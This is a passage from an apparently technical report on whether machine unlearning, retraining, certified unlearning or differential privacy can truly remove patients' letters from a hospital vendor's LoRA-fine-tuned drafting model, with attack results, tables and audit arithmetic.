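Adding the same constant to every score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. So if Wv is the same number for every token, for some direction v, R can move along v by an amount that depends on a patient's diagnosis without changing the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the information in the output can fall to zero while the information in R stays above a fixed amount.

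They also tested real unlearned models. They trained a new output layer to read each layer's activations, using 80% of the questions about the forget set, and tested it on the other 20%. One question in the news benchmark was about the year a television presenter hosted Elton John's stag party. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the new output layer recovered the correct year, 2005, from activations three layers before the end. On TOFU, almost every method leaked more from the activations than from the output.

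The new output layer trains on answers from the forget set, so part of its success could come from patterns in those answers. Running it on a model that never saw the forget set would show how large that part is. Activation patching avoids the problem because it requires no training. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use three models: the original, a reference model that never trained on the forget set, and the unlearned model. For each forgotten fact, they do the following:

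1. Feed the question and its correct answer to the original model and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. Replace the original model's activations at one layer with those of the reference model, just before each word of the answer, and measure how far the log-probability falls.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations.
4. Divide the fall in step 3 by the fall in step 2, limiting the result to between 0 and 1.
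5. Average the results over all layers where the fall in step 2 exceeded 0.05, giving more weight to larger falls.

A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as the reference model's, and 0 means the fact is intact. In one example, researchers had used IdkDPO to make a model unlearn the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned ones lowered it by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The overall score was 0.21. A simpler method, which decodes the hidden states through the model's own output layer, gave 0.80. Unlearning had shifted the activations so that this output layer could no longer decode them, although the rest of the original model still could.

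IdkNLL, the simpler kind of refusal training, changed the hidden states least. In one model trained to say "I don't know", Lee and colleagues measured a score of 0.62 for yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 for names, book titles and biographical details, the kinds of facts a hospital would worry about.

In the largest survey of this kind, *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 398 publicly released models that other researchers had unlearned with eight methods on TOFU. They asked each model questions that alluded to a forgotten author without naming the author. When the model did not give the name, they checked whether any part of it appeared among the ten tokens ranked highest in the middle and later layers. On a scale where 0 is the level of the reference model and 1 is the level before unlearning, the median was 0.69, and 85% of the models retained more than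 the reference model.

The table shows these medians next to Lee and colleagues' scores for the best version of each method. UNDIAL, the only method not yet described, trains a model to match an adjusted copy of its own predictions in which the answer to be forgotten is less likely.

| Method | Median trace left, Song and colleagues (0 is best) | Depth of removal, Lee and colleagues (1 is best) |
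|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| AltPO | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| UNDIAL | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| IdkNLL | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The columns differ partly because one gives the typical model and the other gives a model that Lee and colleagues selected for good overall performance. They found that a score of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not, and only AltPO and UNDIAL exceed it. However, UNDIAL's outputs still differed sharply from the reference model's on membership inference tests. A vendor's settings could matter as much as the method.

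### Relearning and what it shows

Relearning is brief further training that brings back information an unlearned model seemed to have lost. The clearest version trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on unrelated ones. For example, one patient's telephone number can't be inferred from another's, so if training on one number brings back the other, the other must still have been in the weights.

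Song and colleagues suggest that recovery is fast because unlearning often blocks a route that the model uses to retrieve many facts. A few training examples can reopen the route, and then all of those facts return. If unlearning had erased each fact separately, the model would need to see each one again to recover it.

Deeb and Roger established this kind of test in 2024. They had a model with 8 billion weights unlearn facts from its pretraining, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. With each of three unlearning methods, the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on those 157, though the questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of that figure. They also tested invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning, and their results suggest that unlearning is harder to reverse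 for such information. That is mildly encouraging for the vendor, whose adapter learned the letters through fine-tuning.

A defender of unlearning can reply that some of the apparent recovery is new learning, and Reisizadeh and colleagues' results show that this happens. They retrained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the news articles in the forget set. On a measure of word-for-word recall, the GradDiff model rose from 22.5 to 73.2 and the SimNPO model from 13.9 to 78.9. The original model scored only 56.3 before any unlearning, so the retraining must have taught both models more than the original had retained.

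To separate the two effects, researchers can give the same retraining to a reference model that never saw the forget set:

excess recovery = recovery of the unlearned model − recovery of the reference model

Lee and colleagues trained the unlearned models and the reference model for one pass over the forget set. The unlearned models regained the ability to produce the answers far faster than the reference model learned it, so new learning cannot explain most of that recovery.

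Song and colleagues used the same control when they retrained a sample of the 398 models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with stronger traces in their hidden states needed fewer steps to recover (a correlation of −0.70) and showed more excess recovery (+0.35), but the link with excess recovery was weak among models that had passed the usual output test (+0.18). The traces were barely better than guessing at predicting which facts would return (an AUC between 0.50 and 0.56), so the hospital could not use such a test to reassure a particular patient.

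*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) found that no single measure of hidden states predicts leakage under every kind of attack. The study measured how scattered a model's activations were across questions about a supposedly forgotten topic. More scatter went with less leakage when an attacker put examples in the prompt, but the relationship reversed under some other attacks.

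A model that fails to relearn may also have been so badly damaged that it can no longer answer anything. Ataee and Triantafillou tried to remove hazardous knowledge from an 8-billion-weight model with twelve methods and ran a relearning attack on most of the results:

| Result of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model barely changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | about 0 to 0.6 |
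| Model changed but still works on ordinary text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Model damaged throughout | Gradient ascent, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

A vendor that looked only at the last column might pick gradient ascent, which had made the model unusable. The models in the top row regained almost nothing because unlearning had removed so little. Only the models in the middle row were both changed and still usable, and all of them recovered some of the hazardous knowledge.

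In the same study, DPO, which trains a model to prefer substitute answers, disturbed the model's handling of neighbouring subjects more than twice as much as its handling of the target. In the vendor's case, trying to remove a few psychiatric letters could make the tool worse at writing all psychiatric letters.

### Methods that hold up better

The most encouraging results come from Song and colleagues' comparison of different versions of the same method. They measured the share of held-out forgotten facts that returned after relearning, along with Lee and colleagues' score for depth of removal:

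| Version | Depth of removal | Facts that returned |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| IdkDPO | 0.81 | 2.0% |

The deep GradDiff version also scored higher than the shallow one on general usefulness (0.56 against 0.44), so collapse does not explain its resistance to relearning. Approximate unlearning can therefore come close to its goal, at least for short facts about invented people that a model learned through fine-tuning. However, a model that resists relearning may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

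Reisizadeh and colleagues designed a method called PARS to remove information directly from the hidden states. During unlearning, it repeatedly trains extra output layers to recover the forgotten text and changes the model to make them fail. On the news benchmark, word-for-word recall after relearning was 26.8 with PARS, compared with 41.3 for SAM, an earlier method for making models resist relearning. Recall of facts was 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with SAM, down from 63.7 before unlearning. PARS did better than its rivals on this benchmark, but much of the information still came back. Recall of facts the model was supposed to keep also fell from 55.2 to 41.7, about as much as with the other methods. On TOFU, PARS was no better than NPO after relearning.

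Training a model to pass an unlearning test can also make the unlearning less effective. Song and colleagues added a penalty to the unlearning objective for every trace their own measure detected. The measured trace fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after relearning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The training had made the information harder for the measure to detect without removing it. A vendor could accidentally do the same by adjusting its settings until the model passed a chosen test.

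To tell deep unlearning from shallow unlearning, researchers compared the unlearned model with a reference model. Lee and colleagues found that their method ranks models almost identically without a reference, but then no fixed score marks complete removal. The vendor could train a reference adapter on the 4,500 retained letters. That adapter would never have seen the 500 letters, so the vendor could use it instead of the unlearned one.

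### Unlearning an adapter

One way the vendor could apply any of these methods to its adapter is to continue training the existing matrices A and B with an unlearning objective. This overwrites the old values, but the checkpoints and backups described earlier would still contain them.

The other is to freeze the original adapter and train an additional one on top of it. Each adapted matrix then becomes

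W + (a/r)B₁A₁ + (a/r)B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ is the original adapter and B₂A₂ the unlearning adapter. The drafting tool may behave as if it had never seen the 500 letters, but B₁A₁ has not changed at all. Anyone who has the files can leave out B₂A₂ and get the original model back exactly, without any relearning.

Keeping both adapter files may make matters worse, because the unlearning adapter can reveal what the vendor wanted to hide. Someone could run a text through the model with and without the unlearning adapter and look for the words it makes much less probable. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that reconstructed deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. Merging both adapters into the base model and deleting the separate files would prevent this comparison, but the merged model would still retain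 whatever the unlearning method failed to remove.

Cong and colleagues' own method, EASE, also leaves the deployed model's weights unchanged. It trains two small assistant models with LoRA and combines their scores with the deployed model's scores each time it produces a token:

corrected score = original score − β⁻ × deletion assistant + β⁺ × compensation assistant

EASE trains a deletion assistant on the forget set and subtracts what it learned. It also trains a compensation assistant on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones, so that the subtraction does not remove too much. EASE had the best overall result in five of six main TOFU settings. But if the vendor used EASE, it would keep the original adapter and create another file trained on the letters it had promised to remove.

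Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and this can partly undo unlearning. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding alone brought back much of the forgotten information, because the changes made by unlearning were small enough for rounding to erase. The vendor would therefore have to test the model both before and after rounding.

The evidence for adapters is still indirect. Ataee and Triantafillou used LoRA for unlearning, including on TOFU, but ran their relearning attack only on models from which they had tried to remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. The TOFU experiments removed facts learned through fine-tuning, but the facts were short and fictitious. None of these experiments tried to remove confidential letters from a LoRA adapter.

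### Unlearning after the letters are gone

All the methods above need the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the text in that set, refusal training needs the questions the model should refuse, and RMU needs text that triggers the activations it scrambles. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) states that someone must first identify the knowledge and represent it "as forget data".

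A vendor that has deleted the letters therefore can't use the usual unlearning methods. Keeping the letters in case a patient objects would defeat the purpose of deletion. The hospital still has the originals, so it could lend the vendor the 500 letters for the procedure, or run the procedure itself if the vendor handed over the adapter.

To remove a topic, researchers can use public books or articles about it in place of the original text, but a particular patient's telephone number has no public substitute. The vendor could use the adapter to generate letters and then unlearn those, but this would target only what the adapter readily produces. Information that comes out only with the right prompt or after relearning would remain.

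Some researchers are developing source-free methods, which work without the original training data. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, build on a technique that calculates the effect of removing records instead of retraining. Suppose that training has reached a minimum of the loss. The gradient from the retained letters and the gradient from the forgotten ones, g, then cancel out, so the retained letters alone contribute −g. One step of Newton's method towards the minimum for the retained letters gives

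new weights ≈ old weights + H⁻¹g

where H is the Hessian, a table of how the retained letters' loss curves as each pair of weights changes. Calculating H normally requires the retained letters. Ahmed and colleagues estimate it without them, and report theoretical guarantees for the unlearning and preserved performance on the remaining data.

This would help a vendor that had lost the 4,500 retained letters. But computing g in the formula above still requires the 500 letters that the vendor wants to remove, and after a complete deletion the vendor would have neither set. With 40 million weights in the adapter, H would have 1.6 quadrillion entries, so the vendor could only approximate it. The calculation also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, and the vendor probably stopped well short of that after two passes over the letters.

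Recovering forgotten information can require less data than removing it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) studied image classifiers that unlearning methods had made unable to recognise one category of object. They generated random activations, selected those the classifier was least sure about, and labelled them as the missing category. Retraining only the final layer on these made several classifiers recognise the category again, without any real images. For some unlearning methods, the recovery was greater than in a matched classifier that had never seen the category. The attack restored recognition of the category but did not reconstruct any training image, so it is only weak evidence about whether someone could recover a particular patient's letter this way.

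## Which procedures do remove the information?

The surest way to remove what the adapter learned is to destroy the adapter. If the vendor wants to keep a drafting tool, it can train a new adapter without the records in question or use an unlearning method backed by a mathematical proof. Training the original adapter with differential privacy would have limited what it learned about each patient. These options need different data, and some cost far more than others.

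### Destroying the adapter

Removing the adapter restores the original model. Training left the base model's matrices W unchanged, so without the adapter each layer computes with W alone, as it did before fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) both point this out for adapters that make a model forget something, and the arithmetic is the same for an adapter trained on letters.

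The vendor doesn't need the letters to destroy the adapter, so it can still do so after deleting them. It can also download a fresh copy of the base model, which nobody has trained on the letters. Destroying the adapter means losing the drafting tool.

The deletion has to cover everything that contains the adapter's update or depends on it. Suppose the vendor trains the adapter in January and deletes the adapter file in December, along with its checkpoints and backups. In between, the following happens:

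1. In February, an engineer merges the adapter into the base model to make the tool faster. The server now runs a single file of weights, W′ = W + (a/r)BA. Deleting the adapter leaves W′ as it was, and anyone with the public base model can compute W′ − W to get the update back, apart from small rounding errors.
2. In March, the engineer quantises the merged model, rounding its weights to 4 bits so that it runs on a laptop, and saves the result as another file. Rounding blurs the update, but nothing ensures that it blurs the details about patients.
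3. In April, the vendor sends the adapter to a contractor and to a second hospital. The December deletion doesn't reach their disks.
4. In June, the vendor continues training on the second hospital's letters, starting from the January values of A and B. The new steps add to those values and don't reliably erase what the first hospital's letters contributed.
5. In September, the vendor uses the tool to write 20,000 sample letters and trains a smaller model on them. The smaller model never saw a real letter, but the adapter shaped every sample. As described earlier, the evidence on how much such a model inherits is mixed.

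Deleting the January adapter removes none of these. The vendor would also have to delete the merged and quantised files, get the contractor and the second hospital to delete their copies, and retrain the June version from the base model. It would have to delete the September model too, unless it can show that the model inherited nothing about the patients.

Training a second adapter in June, on top of the frozen first one, would not have avoided the problem, because the first adapter would have affected the activations and gradients used to train the second.

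### Retraining without the records

Destroying the adapter without replacing it is excessive if only 500 of the 5,000 patients object. The vendor can instead train a new adapter from the base model on the other 4,500 letters. This achieves the goal of unlearning by definition, provided that the vendor starts with new values of A and B instead of an old checkpoint. The vendor must also delete the old adapter and everything derived from it.

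At four letters per step and two passes, the new run takes 2,250 steps, compared with 2,500 for the original. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on 44,778 hospital discharge summaries in three hours, using a model with 1 billion weights and cutting each summary to 512 tokens. The vendor's model is seven times as large, but the vendor has far less text, so its run should also take hours. If the vendor had fully fine-tuned the model, it could also have restarted from the public base model, but each step would have updated 7 billion weights instead of 40 million. Retraining becomes impractical when the records are in the base model's training data, because the developer would have to repeat the pretraining.

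The harder requirement for retraining an adapter is access to the data. A vendor that has deleted all 5,000 letters can't retrain unless the hospital lends it the 4,500 it would retrain on.

### Training in parts so that less needs redoing

If patients object one at a time, retraining for each objection becomes a burden, even if a run takes only a few hours. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. Deleting a record requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. SISA also divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice, so retraining can resume from the last checkpoint saved before the record was added.

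With ten shards of 500 letters each, the vendor would have ten adapters. One objection would mean retraining one adapter for about 250 steps. Ten objections from random patients would affect 6.5 shards on average, and 500 objections would almost certainly affect all ten, so sharding would save no retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding helped only while the number of requests was below about three times the number of shards.

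On a simple task using shopping records, splitting the training data into 20 shards with 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large image collection, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that accuracy loss to about 2 points, which is encouraging for the vendor because fine-tuning always starts from a pretrained model.

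Sharding takes less compute and storage with adapters because all the shards can share a base model. *SAFE* (2023), which studied this arrangement for classifiers, trained small adapters for hundreds of shards in under 10 minutes on one GPU. The vendor's ten adapters would take 800 megabytes. However, the drafting tool would have to run all ten for every token it writes. Each adapter would also learn from only 500 letters, and small training sets tend to increase memorization. Sharding could therefore make one patient's data easier to remove while exposing the other patients' data more.

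Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, avoid some of the retraining by training different layers of one adapter on different data. Suppose the vendor divides both the letters and the adapter's layers into four groups. It trains the top group of layers on slice 1, the next group on slices 1 and 2, and so on, freezing each group when it is finished. If a patient in slice 3 objects, groups 3 and 4 must be discarded, but groups 1 and 2 can stay because they never depended on that patient's letter. A patient in slice 1 affects every group, so the researchers train several copies with the slices in different orders and keep the one that loses the least. Their method only switches off the affected layers, so a vendor promising destruction should also overwrite them, or their weights will stay in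 the file.

Another approach is to train a separate update for each patient and add the updates together. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores only the total. To remove one contributor, the method retrains that contributor's update and subtracts it. In a test with 500 contributors, this took 250 times less compute than retraining on everyone's data. Simple merging lowers accuracy as the number of contributors grows, so Kuo, Setlur and colleagues developed a version that gives each contributor a mask selecting which merged weights to use. The subtraction is exact only if retraining reproduces the original update, which requires the same random seed, software and hardware. Retraining also requires the record being removed, so a vendor that has already deleted the letter cannot use this method.

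Assuming one letter per patient, these are the costs of a single objection:

| How the vendor trained | Letters to retrain on | Adapters stored | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter on everything | 4,999 | 1 | the other 4,999 |
| Ten shards | 499 | 10 | the other 499 in the shard |
| One merged update per patient | 1 | 1 | the letter to be removed |
| Layers trained on successive slices | none | 1 or more | none |

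A vendor can use one of the last three procedures only if it chose it before training, so a vendor that trained a single adapter in the ordinary way can use only the first.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the basic proof of SISA's guarantee also assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on the model. That assumption fails if patients object because the tool has just reproduced their details. The study restores a guarantee for such cases by drawing each shard independently of the others.

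### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning changes the trained weights instead of starting again, and comes with a proved limit on how much trace the removed records can leave. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, compare two random outcomes. One is the vendor's model after unlearning, and the other is a reference model from a procedure that never had access to the 500 letters. For every set O of possible models, the method must satisfy

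Pr[unlearned model is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model is in O] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical, as with retraining. If ε is 1, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one model as for the other, apart from the small allowance δ.

Earlier proofs mostly required assumptions about the loss that large neural networks don't meet. Koloskova and colleagues avoid those assumptions by using noisy fine-tuning:

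1. Treat all the trained weights as one long list of numbers, and scale the list down if its length (the square root of the sum of squares) exceeds a limit C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained letters, and scale it down if its length exceeds C₁.
3. Move the weights a small step along that gradient and add random noise to each one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total noise is enough for the chosen ε and δ.
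5. Continue ordinary fine-tuning on the retained letters, without noise, until the model works well again.

The proof considers two runs of this procedure, one starting from the model that saw the 500 letters and the other from a model that didn't. After step 1, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Limiting the gradients stops that gap from growing quickly, and the noise hides which starting point the run came from. Step 5 can't bring the information back because it uses only retained letters. For T noisy steps with learning rate γ, the variance of the noise added to each weight at each step is

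σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

Noisy fine-tuning never uses the forget set, unlike gradient ascent and the other approximate methods described earlier, so the vendor could delete the 500 letters first and unlearn them afterwards. But the method still requires the 4,500 retained letters, so a vendor that has deleted everything can't use it either.

Koloskova and colleagues tested noisy fine-tuning on very small image classifiers, removing a random 10% of the training data at ε = 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they used a network with 20,000 weights. Retraining took 18 passes over the data to reach 40% accuracy, and noisy fine-tuning took 10. To reach 50%, retraining took 30 passes and noisy fine-tuning took 23 or 24, depending on the version of the method. In one run, the noisy steps cut the network's accuracy to almost zero, but it overtook the retrained network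 after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning.

Another experiment resembles an adapter more closely. A small new network was trained on top of a frozen image model that had been pretrained on public data. The guarantee covered the whole model because the frozen part was public and didn't change. The saving was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy about 10% sooner than retraining, and on the harder CIFAR-100 it took 32 passes instead of 34 to reach 60%.

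The vendor's adapter has 40 million weights, 2,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network, and the method gets harder to use as the number of weights grows. The simplest certified method adds all the noise at once and needs no letters, but at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 each weight needs noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 × C₀. Across 40 million weights, the noise would have about 61,000 times the norm of the adapter's weights, which would make the adapter useless. Spreading the noise over many steps lets training on the retained letters repair some of the damage, but Koloskova and colleagues still list scaling to very large models as a limitation.

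*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) used attacks to test unlearning methods. It found no violations of the guarantees in two certified methods, while uncertified methods often leaked enough to rule out any ε below 50. Two of the three researchers had also helped develop noisy fine-tuning, so the test was not fully independent of the certified methods. Even so, a saving of 6% to 10% on a run of a few hours is hardly worth the extra complexity, so a vendor that has the retained letters would do better to retrain.

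### Differential privacy before training

Differential privacy limits what training can retain about any one record. The vendor has to choose it before training, and it then applies to every patient, whether or not they object. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one record appears in only one of them. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every event E,

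Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ

The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for each letter and scales it down if it exceeds a limit C. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and averages the result. This limits how far one unusual letter can move the weights, and the noise partly hides its effect. A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data used in each step. In language research, ε is usually between 0.5 and 8, and δ is roughly 1 divided by the number of records.

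The definition directly limits membership inference. Let D include a particular patient's letter and D′ leave it out, and let E be the set of adapters for which an attack concludes that the letter was in the training data. Then Pr[M(D) is in E] is the attack's true-positive rate, and Pr[M(D′) is in E] is its false-positive rate. Substituting these gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · (false-positive rate) + δ

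At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ε = 1, the limit is 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the formula gives 298%, which rules nothing out. Applying the definition to the event that the attack doesn't flag the letter gives a slightly better limit of 99.97%. The table applies these limits to the vendor's 5,000 patients and leaves out δ, which at 0.00001 would add only 0.001 percentage points.

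| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Training patients identified, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 8 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 14 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 37 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 273 |
| 6 | 40% | 2,017 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4,998 |

In the earlier example, the attacker also has letters for 95,000 patients whose records the vendor never used, and would wrongly flag 95 of them at this false-positive rate. At ε = 1, the attacker would correctly flag at most 14 patients, mixed in with the 95 flagged by mistake.

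These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. Lu and colleagues trained private LoRA adapters on a model with 1 billion weights, and at ε = 10 their attacks were close to guessing. Dufour and Duncan found the same for ε between 2 and 6. The earlier experiment on an ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama-2 found 4.3% of training texts at this false-positive rate, which is below the limit for ε = 4. The limit from differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

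A large ε can still protect some details. Suppose a patient's random ten-digit telephone number appears in only one training letter. Without that letter, an attacker's single guess would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the adapter can raise that chance to at most about 1 in 97,000, and nearly all of this comes from δ. If an attacker could already guess a diagnosis half the time, ε = 8 provides practically no guarantee of protection.

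The limit also applies to anything the vendor later computes from the adapter without going back to the letters, including merged and quantised files, later versions trained on other data, and models trained on the adapter's outputs. Dufour and Duncan rely on this when they train a small model on the outputs of private models. If the vendor uses the letters again, the privacy losses add up. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) trained a medical chatbot in three stages, all using patient dialogues, and added the ε of each stage to get the total.

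Differential privacy limits how much each record can influence a model, but it doesn't delete anything. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that if ε is above 0, each record may still contribute something to the model, whereas forgetting requires a contribution of zero. A vendor that trained its adapter with differential privacy can say that the adapter retains little about any patient, but not that it holds nothing derived from the letters.

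### Patients with more than one letter

The guarantee covers whatever unit the vendor treats as one record. If each letter is a record, a patient with many letters gets a weaker guarantee. Koloskova and colleagues give the standard formula: for k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ. If the vendor trains with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per letter, a patient with eight letters gets ε = 8 and δ = 0.24. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the guarantee limits the attack to a 0.27% chance of detecting a patient with one letter, but gives a patient with eight letters almost no guaranteed protection.

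The patients who return most often are likely to be the most seriously ill, so a per-letter guarantee protects them least. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) argues for giving each person the same guarantee however many records they contribute. The vendor could do this by limiting the combined gradient of all of a patient's letters, though that generally reduces accuracy more than a per-letter guarantee does.

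The unit can also be smaller than a letter. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, guaranteed privacy for each sequence of 512 tokens. An 800-token letter would span two sequences, so its ε would double. The hospital therefore needs the vendor to state the unit as well as ε.

### What private training costs

Results for private LoRA adapters range from almost no loss of quality to loss of the entire benefit of fine-tuning. Dufour and Duncan's task, assigning diagnostic codes to discharge summaries, is the closest to the vendor's. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the correct codes that a model finds with the share of its codes that are correct. Bhujel fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on conversations between doctors and patients, then tested it on questions about medical research.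 Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights to write encyclopedia articles, and checked what share of the claims about AI products were true. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) used models with only 11 to 42 million weights to identify abnormalities in radiology reports.

| Study | Measure | Ordinary LoRA | Private LoRA | Base model |
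|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dufour and Duncan | F1 for diagnostic codes | 0.52 | 0.26 (ε = 2) to 0.30 (ε = 6) | – |
| Bhujel | correct answers | 64.2% | 53–55% (ε = 1 to 7) | 55.4% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | true claims | 37.7% | 31.6% (ε = 8), 33.8% (ε = 16) | 32.9% |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | F1 for abnormalities | 0.90 | 0.89 (ε = 10) | – |

Quality fell least, from 0.90 to 0.89, at ε = 10, where the formula rules out almost no membership attack. In Bhujel's experiment, the privately fine-tuned models did no better than the base model on the research questions and, like the base model, answered "yes" to nearly everything. But the private adapters kept most of the improvement in predicting doctors' replies. Private training seems to preserve style and common phrases better than knowledge.

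Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data, and under stricter privacy settings it didn't learn even the most frequent facts they tested. It also tended to make false statements in place of the facts it hadn't learned. These failures could matter less for a drafting tool, which takes a patient's details from the doctor's notes and needs to learn mainly the hospital's layout and wording, but none of these studies tested letter-writing. The vendor also has only 5,000 letters, while each of the three studies whose sizes can be compared used more than 20,000 training documents. With fewer letters, each training step uses a larger share of them, so reaching the same ε requires more noise.

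Private training also takes longer. Dufour and Duncan's ordinary run took 3 hours, and their private runs took 5 to 10 hours. Their best private result was an F1 of 0.33 at ε = 6. They got it by training two larger private models and then training a small one on their outputs, which took 38 to 49 hours.

### Removing names, removing duplicates and training for less time

Many vendors rely on simpler precautions. Segal and colleagues note that removing duplicates or changing the loss can reduce memorization, but neither comes with a guarantee, and new attacks increasingly bypass them. Goldfish loss, for example, leaves random tokens out of the loss so that the model never trains on a complete passage. This reduces word-for-word copying, but the model can still learn the rest of each passage.

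Attackers can sometimes restore names and other identifiers that a vendor has removed. Segal and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers inferred them from the surrounding text with high accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on radiology reports that already had identifiers removed, and the model still reproduced the exact dimensions of a finding (24 × 17 mm) when given part of a report. Sometimes it then produced the next patient's report from the training file.

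Training for fewer passes reduces memorization, but it is hard to tell by how much. Bhujel trained an ordinary adapter for three passes and deliberately overfitted another model for 20 passes to provoke memorization. Six membership attacks did little better than guessing on the three-pass model, with AUCs between 0.515 and 0.548, and the model reproduced none of 25 planted canaries. The attacks did no better on the overfitted model, which also reproduced no canaries, so the tests may have been too weak to detect memorization in either model.

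## Can an auditor verify that a model has forgotten?

Suppose the vendor says it has removed the 500 objecting patients' letters from its adapter, and the hospital hires an auditor to check. The auditor can attack the adapter to try to extract text from the letters. If the attack recovers a patient's real telephone number, the adapter has retained it. But a failed attack does not prove that the adapter has forgotten the letters, because a stronger attack might succeed, as it did on the WikiText adapter.

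### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the auditor enters 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind that doctors type, and finds no leak. If 0.3% of such prompts leaked, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts leak. In a hospital that drafts 100 letters a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean a leak every three or four days on average.

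The limit covers only prompts like the ones the auditor sampled. Ronaghi and colleagues' model leaked much more when prompts included appointment details. An auditor who left those details out could run 1,000 prompts, or a million, without finding the leaks they trigger.

Membership attacks give the auditor a number that can contradict a privacy claim. In the earlier test of a LoRA adapter for Llama-2, the attack identified 4.3% of the training texts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. The inequality that limits attacks under differential privacy can be turned round to give the smallest ε that fits these rates. Leaving out δ,

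ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate) = ln(0.043 / 0.001) ≈ 3.8

If a vendor had claimed ε = 2 for that training run, the result would count against the claim. But an attack that does no better than guessing could not confirm the claim, because it gives only ε ≥ 0, which is true of every training procedure, including one with no privacy protection.

The figure of 3.8 also ignores sampling error. Suppose the auditor had measured the same rates on 5,000 training letters and 5,000 others, with 215 correct flags and 5 false alarms. Those counts could plausibly come from true rates of 3.75% and 0.23%, which would lower the bound to 2.8. The bound can be even lower in small audits. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried a standard method of comparing pairs of unlearned models over ten runs, even an attack with no errors gave a lower bound of zero.

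### When a successful attack counts as proof

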